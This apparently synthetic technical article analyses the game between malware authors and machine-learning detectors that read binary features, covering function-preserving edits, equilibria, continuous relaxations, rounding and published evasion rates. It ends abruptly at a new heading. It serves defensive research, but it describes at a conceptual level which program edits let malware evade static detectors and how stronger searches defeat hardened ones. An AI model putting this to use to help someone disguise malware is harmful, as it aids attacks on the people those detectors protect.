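# Game equilibria when malware evaders choose among discrete edits and detectors read binary features

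## Detectors, program edits and the game between them

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a victim's files for ransom. Antivirus products first caught it by signature, comparing suspicious files with a database of known malicious ones. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, point out that this method catches only malware that somebody has already collected. Detection has therefore moved towards machine learning models, which are trained on many labelled programs and judge files that nobody has seen before. Malware authors respond by altering their programs until the model classifies them as harmless.

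Each side's best move depends on the other's, so researchers have modelled the contest as a game between a defender, who chooses a detector, and an evader, who chooses how to alter malicious programs. The evader's choices are discrete, since a malware author can only add a call to a library function or leave it out, but much of the theory of such games assumes choices that vary smoothly.

### What a static detector reads

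Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment called a sandbox and records what it does. Static analysis is quicker, which is one reason *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023) concentrates on evading it. Commercial antivirus products use both.

Every learned detector starts with a feature map, a function φ that turns a program into the vector of numbers the detector takes as input. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the current public benchmark for static detection, covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and represents each Windows program as a vector of 2,568 numbers. It also sets aside 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, so evasive files do circulate, though the selection does not show how each one avoided detection.

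Such a vector can mix yes-or-no values with other numbers. The older EMBER format, as *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes it, combines file sizes, import counts and a histogram of byte values with flags for, say, whether the file has a digital signature. But many detectors use only flags, because the natural question about a program is often whether it contains something, such as a certain text string or an import of a given API call (a request for a service of the operating system). Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, represented each program by 22,761 zeros and ones, one for each Windows API call found in their collection. The well-known Android detector DREBIN records the presence or absence of permissions, web addresses and app components in the same way. Li and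 Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, note that the best detectors of malicious PDF documents often rely on binary features too. In a PDF, a feature can be a path through the document's internal structure.

Binary feature vectors are long and mostly zeros. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) notes that the list of possible features for apps is very large and that any single app has only a few of them. An evader might therefore change almost any position from zero to one, including positions for useful features. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) cites studies in which API features consistently rank among the strongest predictors in trained detectors, and imports are among the easier things to add to a program.

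### Edits that leave the program working

The evader needs function-preserving edits, which change a program but leave its behaviour intact. Ling and colleagues split this requirement into three parts: the edited file must still follow the file format, still run, and still do its harm. An edit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, flipping one byte in a program's stored data usually respects the format but may well crash the program.

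Most published attacks on static detectors use a few kinds of edits. Some append content to the end of the file, where it never executes. Others add imports or API calls that the program doesn't need, or insert unused code, either instructions without effect or whole pieces of harmless software. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues transplanted code from benign Android apps into malicious ones. They made only additions to avoid hindering the malicious function. Al-Dujaili and colleagues imposed the same rule on their API vectors by allowing zeros to become ones but not the reverse.

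A malicious program usually has the features that give it away because it uses them. Ransomware, for example, cannot work without the calls that read and write files. *StratDef* (2022) sorts DREBIN's feature families by whether an evader can add to them or remove from them, and finds that some removal is possible where the malware's author can rewrite code to the same effect or disguise a call. A disguised call tends to show up as a new feature, so removing one feature this way often adds another. Assuming that evaders can only add features is thus a good first approximation, though it slightly understates what they can do.

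No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define preserved behaviour by a set of tests that the original and edited programs must both pass, and Ling and colleagues recommend running the two in the same sandbox and comparing them. In practice, the permitted edits are those that have passed such checks. Pierazzi and colleagues also require that the edited program look plausible to a human analyst and that the edits survive preprocessing, such as the removal of dead code before the detector reads the file.

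### Notation, and why the evader's problem splits by file

Write z for a program and E(z) for the set of function-preserving edits available for it, including the choice to change nothing. An edit e turns z into e(z), and the detector reads φ(e(z)). The reachable set collects everything the detector could be shown:

R(z) = { φ(e(z)) : e ∈ E(z) }

E(z) may be infinite because an evader can append text of any length. But with m binary features, R(z) has at most 2^m members, so the evader always has finitely many outcomes to choose from.

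The evader's set of options can be finite and still very large. Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the evader choose any vector that keeps the original's ones, with or without additional ones, which gives 2^(m−k) options when the original has k of the m features. For a program with 100 of the 22,761 API calls, that is 2^22,661. They use this set in place of R(z), but some of its vectors may not correspond to a working program.

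Let w stand for the detector's parameters, for example the weights it gives to the features, and let ℓ(w, x, y) be the loss when the detector with parameters w reads the vector x and the true label is y (1 for malicious, 0 for benign). With malicious programs z₁, …, zₙ and benign programs b₁, …, bₖ, the total loss is

L(w, e₁, …, eₙ) = Σᵢ ℓ(w, φ(eᵢ(zᵢ)), 1) + Σⱼ ℓ(w, φ(bⱼ), 0)

The benign programs carry no edits, on the assumption that honest developers have no interest in making their software look malicious.

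Now fix w and let the evader make this loss as large as possible. The benign terms do not depend on the evader at all. Each edit eᵢ appears in exactly one of the remaining terms, so the evader can maximise each term on its own:

max over (e₁, …, eₙ) of Σᵢ ℓ(w, φ(eᵢ(zᵢ)), 1) = Σᵢ max over eᵢ ∈ E(zᵢ) of ℓ(w, φ(eᵢ(zᵢ)), 1)

An evader's strategy is one choice of edit for each malicious file. With 1,000 files and two possible edits for each, there are 2^1,000 joint strategies, but finding the best one takes only 2,000 evaluations of the detector, because the evader can choose each file's edit separately. This remains true if the defender picks a detector at random, since the expected loss is still a sum over files.

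The training objective of Al-Dujaili and colleagues has exactly this form, with one maximum per malicious file. Li and Vorobeychik model the evader as a collection of adversaries, one for each malicious file. Their function O(w, x) takes the detector w and the original vector x and returns the altered vector. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) proved a related result under their own smoothness assumptions. They showed that a game between a learner and one adversary controlling n data points has the same equilibria as a game with n + 1 players, one per data point plus the learner.

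The evader can choose edits for each file separately only if the files are independent. If it had a fixed amount of work to spread over all files, or had to apply a single edit to a whole campaign, it would have to solve for all the files jointly.

### Best responses and equilibria on a single file

Since the problem splits, one file is enough to define the rest. Suppose φ extracts three flags from a malicious program z. The first marks something the malicious function needs, the second a particular import, and the third a string typical of harmless software. Unedited, z has the vector (1, 0, 0). The evader can add the import (edit A) or append benign text (edit B), but doing both breaks the file. Each detector sums the weights of the flags that are present and raises an alarm if the total is above zero.

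Suppose also that the defender can choose between two detectors. The text detector has weights (1, 0, −3), so it treats the string as evidence that a program is legitimate. The import detector has weights (1, −3, 0) and treats the import the same way. A detector that ignored both the string and the import would catch z every time, but assume it would also flag so many legitimate programs that the defender cannot run it.

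| Evader's choice | Vector | Text detector | Import detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 0, 0) | 1, alarm | 1, alarm |
| A: added import | (1, 1, 0) | 1, alarm | −2, no alarm |
| B: appended benign text | (1, 0, 1) | −2, no alarm | 1, alarm |

The defender loses 1 if the file gets through and 0 if not. A best response is a player's best choice against a given choice by the other player. The evader's best response is B against the text detector and A against the import detector. The defender's best response is the text detector against A and the import detector against B.

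Suppose the game is zero-sum, meaning that the evader gains exactly what the defender loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. No pair of pure strategies, in which each player makes a definite choice, is an equilibrium here, because the evader's best response to the text detector is B, the defender's best response to B is the import detector, the evader's best response to the import detector is A, and the defender's best response to A is the text detector. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If the defender picks one of the two detectors at random with equal probability, A and B each evade detection half the time. If the evader also picks A or B with equal probability, both detectors do equally well. Neither player can then gain by deviating, so this pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium.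 The defender's expected loss at this equilibrium, ½, is the game value, which is the defender's expected loss in a zero-sum game when both sides play optimally.

Drawing one of the two detectors at random differs from averaging their weights. The averaged weights are (1, −1.5, −1.5), which give both edited files a score of −0.5, so both edits would always succeed.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, studied a game with finitely many attack vectors and classifiers and found that the defender must randomise at equilibrium.

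A game in which the players' interests are not exact opposites is a general-sum game. Suppose the evader still gains 1 from getting through, but edit A takes extra work that lowers the evader's payoff by 0.2, while edit B takes none. The defender's losses stay the same. If the defender runs the text detector with probability p, the evader's expected payoff is now 1 − p − 0.2 from edit A and p from edit B. These are equal at p = 0.4, so in the Nash equilibrium the defender runs the import detector, which catches edit B, 60 per cent of the time. The evader still chooses each edit half the time, because this leaves the defender indifferent between the detectors, and the defender still loses ½ on average. Brückner and colleagues argue for general-sum models because a fraudster's profit is not simply the opposite of a filter's errors. They also warn that when a game has several Nash equilibria,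 players who follow different ones can both end up arbitrarily badly off.

All this assumes that both players move at once. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits first and the evader responds to what it sees. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, prefer this model where the evader can probe the detector before sending anything. If the defender must commit to a single detector, the evader picks the edit that beats it and the defender loses 1. If the defender can commit to probabilities, and the evader learns those but not the draw, the defender's expected loss in the zero-sum game is again ½. In the general-sum version, a defender who commits to the text detector with probability 0.41 leaves the evader slightly better off with B. B then gets through 41 per cent of the time, so announcing the plan cuts the defender's expected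 loss from 0.5 to 0.41.

### Where the models came from

The first of these games modelled spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) set a classifier that incurs costs for its errors against an adversary that incurs a cost for each feature it changes. They proved that a Nash equilibrium exists when every change is either possible at a fixed cost or impossible. They left the general case open, partly because there are so many strategies. Ten binary features give 1,024 possible vectors and so 2^1,024 possible classifiers. They solved the game for one move by each player, in which the adversary finds its lowest-cost evasion of a naive Bayes filter and the filter then adapts. Finding that evasion is an optimisation problem over yes-or-no choices, and it is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all its instances quickly. Lowd and Meek (2005),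 in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assumed that the adversary doesn't know the classifier but can send it test queries. For linear classifiers, their results depended heavily on the kind of feature. With continuous features, the adversary can get as close as it likes to the lowest-cost evasion by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. With Boolean features, even deciding whether a given feature ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, but an adversary whose changes all have the same cost can still find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum.

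In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer gave conditions for a unique Nash equilibrium between a learner and an adversary whose costs need not be opposed. They followed with the Stackelberg version in 2011. Kanzow found a flaw in the proof of the 2009 theorem, and the three published a corrected version in 2012. These results require, among other conditions, action sets without gaps, which binary features do not provide. Li and Vorobeychik noted that few methods handled binary features, although many spam and malware detectors use them.

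### Three substitutions

Malware detection research often replaces the discrete problem with a related one. The file with two edits shows what can go wrong when it does.

One substitution is a continuous relaxation, which lets each flag take any value between 0 and 1 so that gradient methods apply. In the example, it would allow the vector (1, ½, ½), which scores −0.5 with both detectors and passes both. This raises the game value from ½ to 1, even though no real program can contain half an import and half a text.

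Another replaces programs with feature vectors. In such a feature-space model, the evader edits the vector directly, for instance under the add-only rule. That rule permits (1, 1, 1), which also passes both detectors, and the value is again 1. However, the program with both edits does not run.

The last substitution replaces a full search for evasions with a heuristic one, which is usual when there are thousands of features. Many methods for training detectors and computing equilibria rely on a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns an evasion against a given detector. Suppose the oracle's search tries imports but never appended text. It then finds no evasion against the text detector, and the defender records a loss of 0 where a full search would have found 1. An incomplete search therefore makes the evader look weaker than it is, whereas fractions and unrestricted vectors made it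 look stronger in this example. Underestimating the evader is the more dangerous mistake for a defender about to deploy the detector.

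## What changes when binary features are treated as fractions

In 2012, Brückner and colleagues proved that a game between a learner and an adversary who alters the data has at least one pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if it meets certain conditions. Binary features violate one of these conditions, so the usual fix is a continuous relaxation, which lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1. Whether this changes the outcome depends on the detector's formula, the evader's budget and the loss function.

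### The existence theorem and the condition that fails

In their game the learner picks weights w for a linear score w·x, and the adversary replaces the original feature vectors x₁, …, xₙ with new ones x₁′, …, xₙ′. Each player minimises its own cost:

learner: Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ Ω(w)

adversary: Σᵢ dᵢ m(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + τ Ψ(x, x′)

Here ℓ and m are the two loss functions, and the positive constants cᵢ and dᵢ weight the data points. Ω and Ψ are regularisers, penalties for large weights and for large changes to the data, and ρ and τ set their strength. The paper's Assumption 2 has three parts:

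- Both loss functions are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the score.
- Both regularisers are twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, which means that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic function.
- The learner's set of weights W and the adversary's set of vectors φ(X)ⁿ are non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex. A convex set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

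Lemma 1 then states that the game has at least one Nash equilibrium. To see why, hold the adversary's vectors fixed. The learner's cost is a sum of convex functions of w plus a strongly convex one, so exactly one w in W minimises it. The same holds for the adversary when w stays fixed, because the score is linear in xᵢ′ as well. Each player therefore has a single best response, and it moves continuously as the other player's choice moves. Now combine the two into one map, which takes (w, x′) to the learner's best response to x′ and the adversary's best response to w. This is a continuous map from a compact convex set into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem such a map leaves at least one point where it is. At that point each choice is already the best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. (Brückner and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for these last steps.)

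If φ(X) contains only binary vectors, it cannot be convex unless it has just one vector, because the midpoint of two different binary vectors is not binary. For example, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (½, ½). The adversary still has a best response, since it has finitely many vectors to compare, but a slight shift in the learner's weights can switch that response from one edit to another with nothing in between. A best-response map with such jumps need not have a fixed point. The lemma's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a binary game can still have a pure equilibrium, although the game with the file, the text detector and the import detector had none.

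### How the spam study obtained a convex set

Brückner and colleagues ran into this in their email experiments. They turned each message into a binary vector with one entry per term, between about 215,000 and 582,000 entries depending on the collection. They then used kernel principal component analysis, a change of coordinates that preserves the inner products between training emails, to map each vector to n real numbers, where n is the number of training emails. Finally, they "notionally" restricted the adversary to a ball in that space. The ball is convex and compact, so Lemma 1 applies. Real emails occupy only isolated points of the ball, but the modelled adversary may move to any point in it, and getting from a point that isn't an email back to one that is remains a separate problem.

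They also count the adversary's changes in fractions. For each email, they add up the increases in the entries and report the sum as word additions. On one collection, the equilibrium adversary made 22.5 additions and 31.2 deletions per spam email. The 22.5 additions could be about 22 whole words, or a tenth of each of 225 words.

The penalty grows with the squared distance between the old vector and the new one, so spreading a change over fractions of several words reduces it. If adding one whole word incurs a penalty of 1 unit, adding a tenth of each of ten equally useful words incurs 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and changes the score just as much. This reduction disappears with whole words, because the squared distance is then the number of changed entries.

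The resulting filters still did well. Brückner and colleagues trained on older messages and tested on later ones, whose senders had used whole words. The Nash version of the support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, significantly beat the ordinary version in 65 comparisons and lost in 2. So the fractional game can be a good way to train a filter, but these experiments did not examine whether the filter is an equilibrium strategy against senders limited to whole words.

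### When fractions do no harm

A more direct fix keeps the original coordinates and replaces {0, 1} with the interval [0, 1]. This relaxation lets the evader choose any point in the cube instead of only its corners. The integrality gap is the difference between the evader's best result with fractional choices and its best result with binary ones. If the gap is zero, the relaxation has not changed the best result the evader can achieve against a given detector.

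Allowing fractional flips does not help the evader when the score is linear and the limit on the number of flips is a whole number. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained linear classifiers against an adversary who deletes K features from each data point. Suppose three features contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a malicious file's score and K is 2. The adversary deletes the first two, which lowers the score by 5. Deleting the first feature and half of each of the others uses the same budget but lowers the score by only 4.5. If αⱼ is the fraction of feature j deleted, the fractional problem maximises a linear function over the set where every αⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and the αⱼ add up to K. A linear function reaches its maximum at a vertex of this set, and at every vertex each αⱼ is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to an evader who adds features.

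This equivalence was useful to Globerson and Roweis because a linear programme has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. For contributions a₁, …, a_d, the largest possible reduction equals the smallest value of

K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ aⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0

In the example, z = 2 and v = (1, 0, 0) give 2·2 + 1 = 5 again. Replacing the adversary's maximisation with a minimisation turns the training problem into a single quadratic programme, which standard solvers handle efficiently. The programme needs roughly one variable per feature per data point, and the authors estimate that it is practical up to around a thousand features and a thousand data points.

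The relaxation is also harmless if the loss is convex in the features and the evader may use the whole cube. Every point in the cube is a weighted average of corners, and a convex function's value at that average is never larger than the average of its values at those corners, so for any fractional point, some corner is at least as good for the evader. The hinge and logistic losses are convex in the features when the score is linear. A neural network's loss usually isn't, because its score is not linear.

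The maximum can be hard to find even when it is known to lie at a corner. Globerson and Roweis also considered an adversary who must delete the same K features from every data point. The total loss is still convex in the deletions, so whole deletions are still optimal, but they saw no efficient way to find the best set short of trying them all.

### One and a half edits

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 5 and flags every file that scores above 0. The evader has a budget of 3 units and two possible edits, each of which uses 2 units and lowers the score by 4. The evader can make only one whole edit, which leaves a score of 1, so the detector flags the file. If features can take fractional values, the evader can use the remaining unit to make half of the other edit. One and a half edits lower the score by 6, to −1, so the detector doesn't flag the file.

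The integrality gap is 2 points of score, and it reverses the verdict. There would be no gap with a budget of 2 or 4, because the evader could use up the whole budget on whole edits.

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) bounds the gap between deleting whole features and deleting fractions of them for a linear classifier. The adversary deletes features that have unequal values, subject to a limit on the total value deleted. The relaxation is exact if every value is 0 or 1 and the limit is a whole number. Otherwise, some optimal fractional solution has at most one fractional entry, so the gap is never larger than the effect of a single feature. If every weight is capped at a constant C, then with a margin parameter γ and inputs of bounded size, the relaxation changes the optimal training loss by at most C/γ. The gap therefore matters little for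 a detector with thousands of small weights, but with a few large weights it can matter for every file whose score ends up within one edit of the threshold.

This error is on the cautious side. The fractional choices include all the whole ones, so the relaxed evader is at least as strong as the real one, and a defender who can stop the relaxed evader can also stop the real one. But to catch the file with one and a half edits, which no real evader can make, the defender would have to lower the threshold below −1. Every legitimate program scoring between −1 and 0 would then raise a false alarm.

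### A score that dips between 0 and 1

Suppose a detector scores a single feature t as 1 − 8t(1 − t). The score is 1 at t = 0 and at t = 1, so the detector catches the file with or without the feature. At t = ½ the score is −1 and the file passes. This evasion exists only because the formula dips between the two values that a program can have, and it doesn't depend on a budget.

Gradient methods mispredict the score from the first step. The slope of the score is −8 + 16t, which is −8 at t = 0. Extending that slope to t = 1 suggests a score of −7, but the true score is 1. A search in small steps settles at t = ½, and rounding to either 0 or 1 brings the score back to 1.

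With another formula, the search can miss a real evasion. If the score is 1 − 2t², its slope at t = 0 is zero, so a gradient search that starts from the unedited file stays there. Yet adding the feature (t = 1) lowers the score to −1.

On binary inputs, 1 − 8t(1 − t) is the same detector as the constant 1. The two differ only at fractional values of t, which no program has, but this makes them different detectors in the relaxed game. A neural network also has an output at every fractional point, and ordinary training on binary vectors does little to determine it. Two networks that classify all software identically can therefore have quite different relaxed games.

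### Half of each edit is not a coin flip

A fractional feature vector can give the learner a different loss from the random choice between edits that it seems to represent. Suppose an evader chooses with equal probability between two edits, which lead to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the detector has weights (2, −2). The learner uses the hinge loss, which for a malicious file is max(0, 1 − score). The vector (1, 0) scores 2 and has a loss of 0, while (0, 1) scores −2 and has a loss of 3. The random choice therefore has an average loss of 1.5, but the averaged vector (½, ½) scores 0 and has a loss of 1.

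By Jensen's inequality, a learner with a convex loss has at most as much loss on the average of the evader's binary feature vectors as it has on average over the vectors themselves. The two are equal if the loss is linear over that range. Otherwise, the averaged vector understates the loss a randomising evader causes. In the case of the one and a half edits, by contrast, fractions made the evader look too strong.

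Training on the averaged vector can produce a bad detector. Weights of (4, −2) give (½, ½) a score of 1 and a loss of 0, the minimum. But against an evader who flips a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same weights have an expected loss of 1.5, because (0, 1) still scores −2. Assigning probabilities to whole edits avoids this problem. These probabilities form a convex set and the expected loss is linear in them, so mixed strategies make the evader's choices convex without changing the game.

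### Rounding

A fractional solution has to be converted into a binary vector that a program could have. Deterministic rounding sets values of 0.5 or more to 1 and the rest to 0. Randomised rounding treats each value as the probability of setting it to 1, so 0.7 becomes 1 with a 70% chance.

Deterministic and randomised rounding both fail on the file with two edits, where the fractional solution is (1, ½). Deterministic rounding gives (1, 1), which costs 4, more than the evader's budget of 3. Randomised rounding gives (1, 1) or (1, 0) with equal probability. Its average cost is 3 and its average score is −1, as in the fractional solution, but (1, 1) is over budget and the detector catches (1, 0).

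Randomised rounding does suggest a better way to fill in a function between the corners. For a function f defined on sets of features, the multilinear extension is

F(x) = Σ_S f(S) · ∏_{j∈S} xⱼ · ∏_{j∉S} (1 − xⱼ)

The multilinear extension of f is the expected value of f when each feature j is present with probability xⱼ, independently of the others. The survey *Submodular Functions* (2009) defines it equivalently as the only multilinear function that agrees with f at the corners of the cube. For the score that dipped to −1 at t = ½, the extension is the constant 1, which removes the false evasion.

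*Submodular Stochastic Probing on Matroids* (2013) notes that the extension is linear in each coordinate separately. The evader can therefore start at any fractional point and move one coordinate at a time to 0 or 1, whichever is better, without doing worse. After m such moves the point is a corner, so there is no integrality gap over the full cube for any function f.

The sum has 2^m terms, too many to compute for 22,761 API calls, so in practice one estimates it by averaging the detector's outputs on randomly drawn binary vectors. Finding the maximum is no easier than before, because it equals the value of the best binary choice, which is NP-hard to find in general.

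Drawing each feature independently is also a limitation. In the hinge-loss example, the point (½, ½) represents four equally likely vectors, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), whose losses of 1, 0, 3 and 1 average 1.25. A coin flip between the two single edits, (1, 0) and (0, 1), has an average loss of 1.5. No fractional point represents this coin flip, because independent draws that can produce either edit alone can also produce both or neither, and an evader may have no working program with both.

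If all edits cost the same, pipage rounding can keep the result within budget. It repeatedly takes two fractional entries and raises one while lowering the other by the same amount, until one of them is whole. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) states the randomised version, which never exceeds the permitted number of edits and includes each edit with probability equal to its fractional value. If the evader's gain is submodular, meaning that an edit helps less the more edits are already in place, the expected gain is at least the value of the multilinear extension. Evasion gains are often not submodular. When a file gets through only with two edits together, the second edit helps more than the first, so the guarantee no longer applies.

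The randomised version needs no evaluations of the detector. The older deterministic version needs on the order of N² evaluations for N features, according to *Fast Sampling for Linear Inverse Problems of Vectors and Tensors* (2023), or about 518 million per file for 22,761 features.

### Training against rounded evasions

In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained a malware detector by searching, at every step, for a damaging version of each malicious file in the batch and then updating the network on the versions they found. The justification is Danskin's theorem, which implies that for a differentiable loss, the gradient at an exact solution of the evader's problem gives a direction in which the detector can improve the overall objective. Binary features don't invalidate this result, because it concerns the detector's parameters, which remain continuous, but they do make the evader's best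 vector harder to find.

The study compared four search methods. Two follow the gradient through fractional feature values for 50 steps and then round to binary values, using either a fixed threshold or a random threshold for each feature. The other two use the gradient to move directly between binary vectors, switching on either several features or one at each step. The training, validation and test sets together contained 19,000 malicious and 19,000 harmless Windows programs. The table gives the percentage of malicious test files that evaded each detector. The last column shows results for an earlier search method by Grosse and colleagues, which was not used to train any of these detectors.

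| Detector trained against | Fixed threshold | Random threshold | Several features a step | One feature a step | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered malware | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed threshold | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
| Random threshold | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| Several features a step | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| One feature a step | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

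Every detector resisted the search it had trained against, but the one trained on single-feature steps had almost no defence against the other four. A low evasion rate against the training search is therefore very little evidence that a detector will resist other searches. The detector trained with random thresholds did best. Its accuracy on unaltered files fell only from 91.9 to 91.3 per cent, although false alarms rose from 8.2 to 11.8 per cent.

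Al-Dujaili and colleagues attribute the advantage of random thresholds to variety. Random thresholds can round the same fractional solution to different binary vectors, and during training the network saw about four distinct vectors per malicious file, against 2.6 with a fixed threshold. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, since the search that switched on several features produced 3.5 vectors per file and gave a weaker detector. Even four is a tiny sample of the vectors open to the evader. Training only approximated a solution to the evader's problem, as the 35 per cent in the last column shows.

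### PAD and the concave inner problem

Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *PAD*, objected that heuristic searches of this kind aren't guaranteed to get near the worst case. They set out to reformulate the evader's problem so that gradient methods could solve it.

PAD adds a second network to the malware detector. This adversary detector computes a score ψ(x) for how far a vector lies from ordinary software, and its architecture makes ψ convex in x. If the score passes a threshold, the system does not accept a verdict of "harmless" and calls for further analysis. The evader therefore has to get past both networks, and during training Li and colleagues model it as maximising

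F(x′) − λψ(x′)

over a box that gives each feature a lower and an upper limit. F is the malware detector's loss and λ sets the weight of the second network. Suppose the slope of F changes at a rate of at most L and ψ curves upwards at a rate of at least M. If λM is larger than L, the curvature of ψ outweighs any upward curvature in F, and the difference is strongly concave. It then has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches from any starting point.

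A concave objective has one peak, usually at a fractional point, whereas the convex loss has its maximum at a corner but may have many local peaks. Li and colleagues deliberately accept fractional solutions because the box contains every binary vector the evader could use, so a detector that withstands the worst point in the box also withstands the worst binary vector. By the same reasoning, they ignore side-effect features during training. The second network also learns to treat fractional inputs as anomalies. Training uses rounding only to choose among three candidate moves at each step. The method keeps the move whose rounded result scores best, because early experiments gave more robust detectors that way.

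The argument from the box is sound if the training really finds the peak and the detector really withstands it. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how close the search gets. After T steps with d features, the share of the possible improvement that the search has still missed is at most

exp(−(T/d) · r)

where r depends on the curvatures and is below 1. Their experiments use 10,000 features. With 100 steps, the number in their tests of the attack, the bound is no better than exp(−0.01), or about 0.99. So the theorem guarantees only that the search achieves about one per cent of the possible improvement. It may do far better in practice, but the proof doesn't show it. The concavity was not complete either. When the authors measured the curvature on 100 test examples from each of two collections of Android apps, some directions on the collection called Malscan still curved upwards.

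On unaltered apps, the PAD detector was slightly less accurate than a plain network, at 97.63 against 99.18 per cent on the DREBIN collection and 95.54 against 97.70 per cent on Malscan. Its false alarm rate on Malscan was 8.58 per cent, compared with 2.73 per cent for the plain network. This increase cannot be attributed to treating features as fractions, because a detector trained on a mixture of attacks without PAD's second network had a rate of 8.84 per cent. Against 27 attacks on Malscan, PAD kept its accuracy above 83.45 per cent, except against an attack that imitates many harmless apps in turn, which reduced it to 65.45 per cent.

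### How much the rounding matters

Those accuracies depend on how well the attackers search and how they round. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, tested the effect of rounding by itself. They ran two existing gradient searches on the binary features of Malscan apps, one that keeps the number of changed features small and one that keeps the Euclidean distance small. They then rounded the same fractional solutions with the two standard methods and with one of their own, which takes account of how much each feature matters to the detector. The table shows the percentage of malicious apps that evaded each detector.

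| Detector | Few features, best standard rounding | Few features, new rounding | Small distance, best standard rounding | Small distance, new rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.88 | 100 | 49.45 | 100 |
| Trained with random thresholds | 78.64 | 85.95 | 26.10 | 68.36 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 81.31 | 92.56 | 37.18 | 65.37 |
| PAD | 69.91 | 79.64 | 8.25 | 36.82 |

Rounding matters most for the search that keeps the Euclidean distance small. This search makes small fractional changes to many features, for the same reason that the modelled spammer prefers tenths of words, and most of those changes vanish when rounded. Against PAD, it gets 8 per cent of malicious apps through with standard rounding and 37 per cent when the same fractional solutions are rounded more carefully, so a test using only standard rounding would underestimate evasion.

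Jafari and Shameli-Sendi then designed a search specifically for binary features. It evaded PAD for 36.34 per cent of the malicious apps with fewer than 10 changed features, for 89.79 per cent with up to 50, and for 94.56 per cent with no limit. With no limit, it also evaded the network trained with random thresholds for 99.45 per cent of the apps and the network trained on a mixture of attacks for 96.62 per cent. The earlier figures for PAD therefore largely reflected weak attacks, and the trained detector did not withstand the worst binary vectors, however well it did on fractional ones. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed only the feature vectors and did not build the altered apps, so the share of real apps that could evade PAD may well be lower.

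Defenders have also begun to train detectors without fractional feature values. *DeepTrust* (2025), an Android malware detector, adapts a fast form of adversarial training to binary inputs by accumulating discrete changes to the features.

### Searching for whole choices exactly

A decision tree's output changes only where a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search for an evasion. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) therefore wrote the search for the smallest evasion as a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the programme finds an evasion at the exact minimum distance, if one exists, which is why *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) uses it as the strongest attacker with full knowledge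 of the model.

Solvers for these programmes still use fractions, but only as bounds. In the example of the file with two edits, the relaxed solution (1, ½) scores −1, so no whole solution can score lower. The solver then splits the problem on the fractional edit. Without that edit, the best score is 1, from making the other edit alone. With it, 1 unit of budget remains, which is enough for half of the other edit and gives a score of −1, so the solver splits again on the other edit. Leaving that one out gives 1, and including it exceeds the budget. With no branches left, the solver has proved that the evader's best whole choice scores 1 and the detector catches it. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

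An exact solution over features can still fail to produce working malware. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) ran the mixed-integer attack on four tree-based detectors and evaded all of them with every one of 3,416 malicious test documents. None of the PDF files rebuilt from the evasive feature vectors was still malicious, because the solver had removed the exploit.

Two papers from 2026 instead use whole-number variables for the edits. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradient search to choose among complete edits to Android apps, so the calculation includes all the features that each edit changes. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) likewise gives the evader a discrete set of changes that leave a Windows program valid and working. It treats training as a bilevel problem, in which the defender's optimisation contains the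 evader's.

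## Nash equilibrium with a finite set of edits

Treating the evader's edits as discrete avoids the errors of the continuous relaxation, but it loses the convexity that the existence theorem for pure equilibria requires. Equilibria still exist when the set of edits is finite, provided that the players may randomise. The loss function determines whether the defender has to randomise or only the evader does. How much a randomised detector gains in practice depends largely on whether the evader can try again after a failure.

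### Two detectors and two edits

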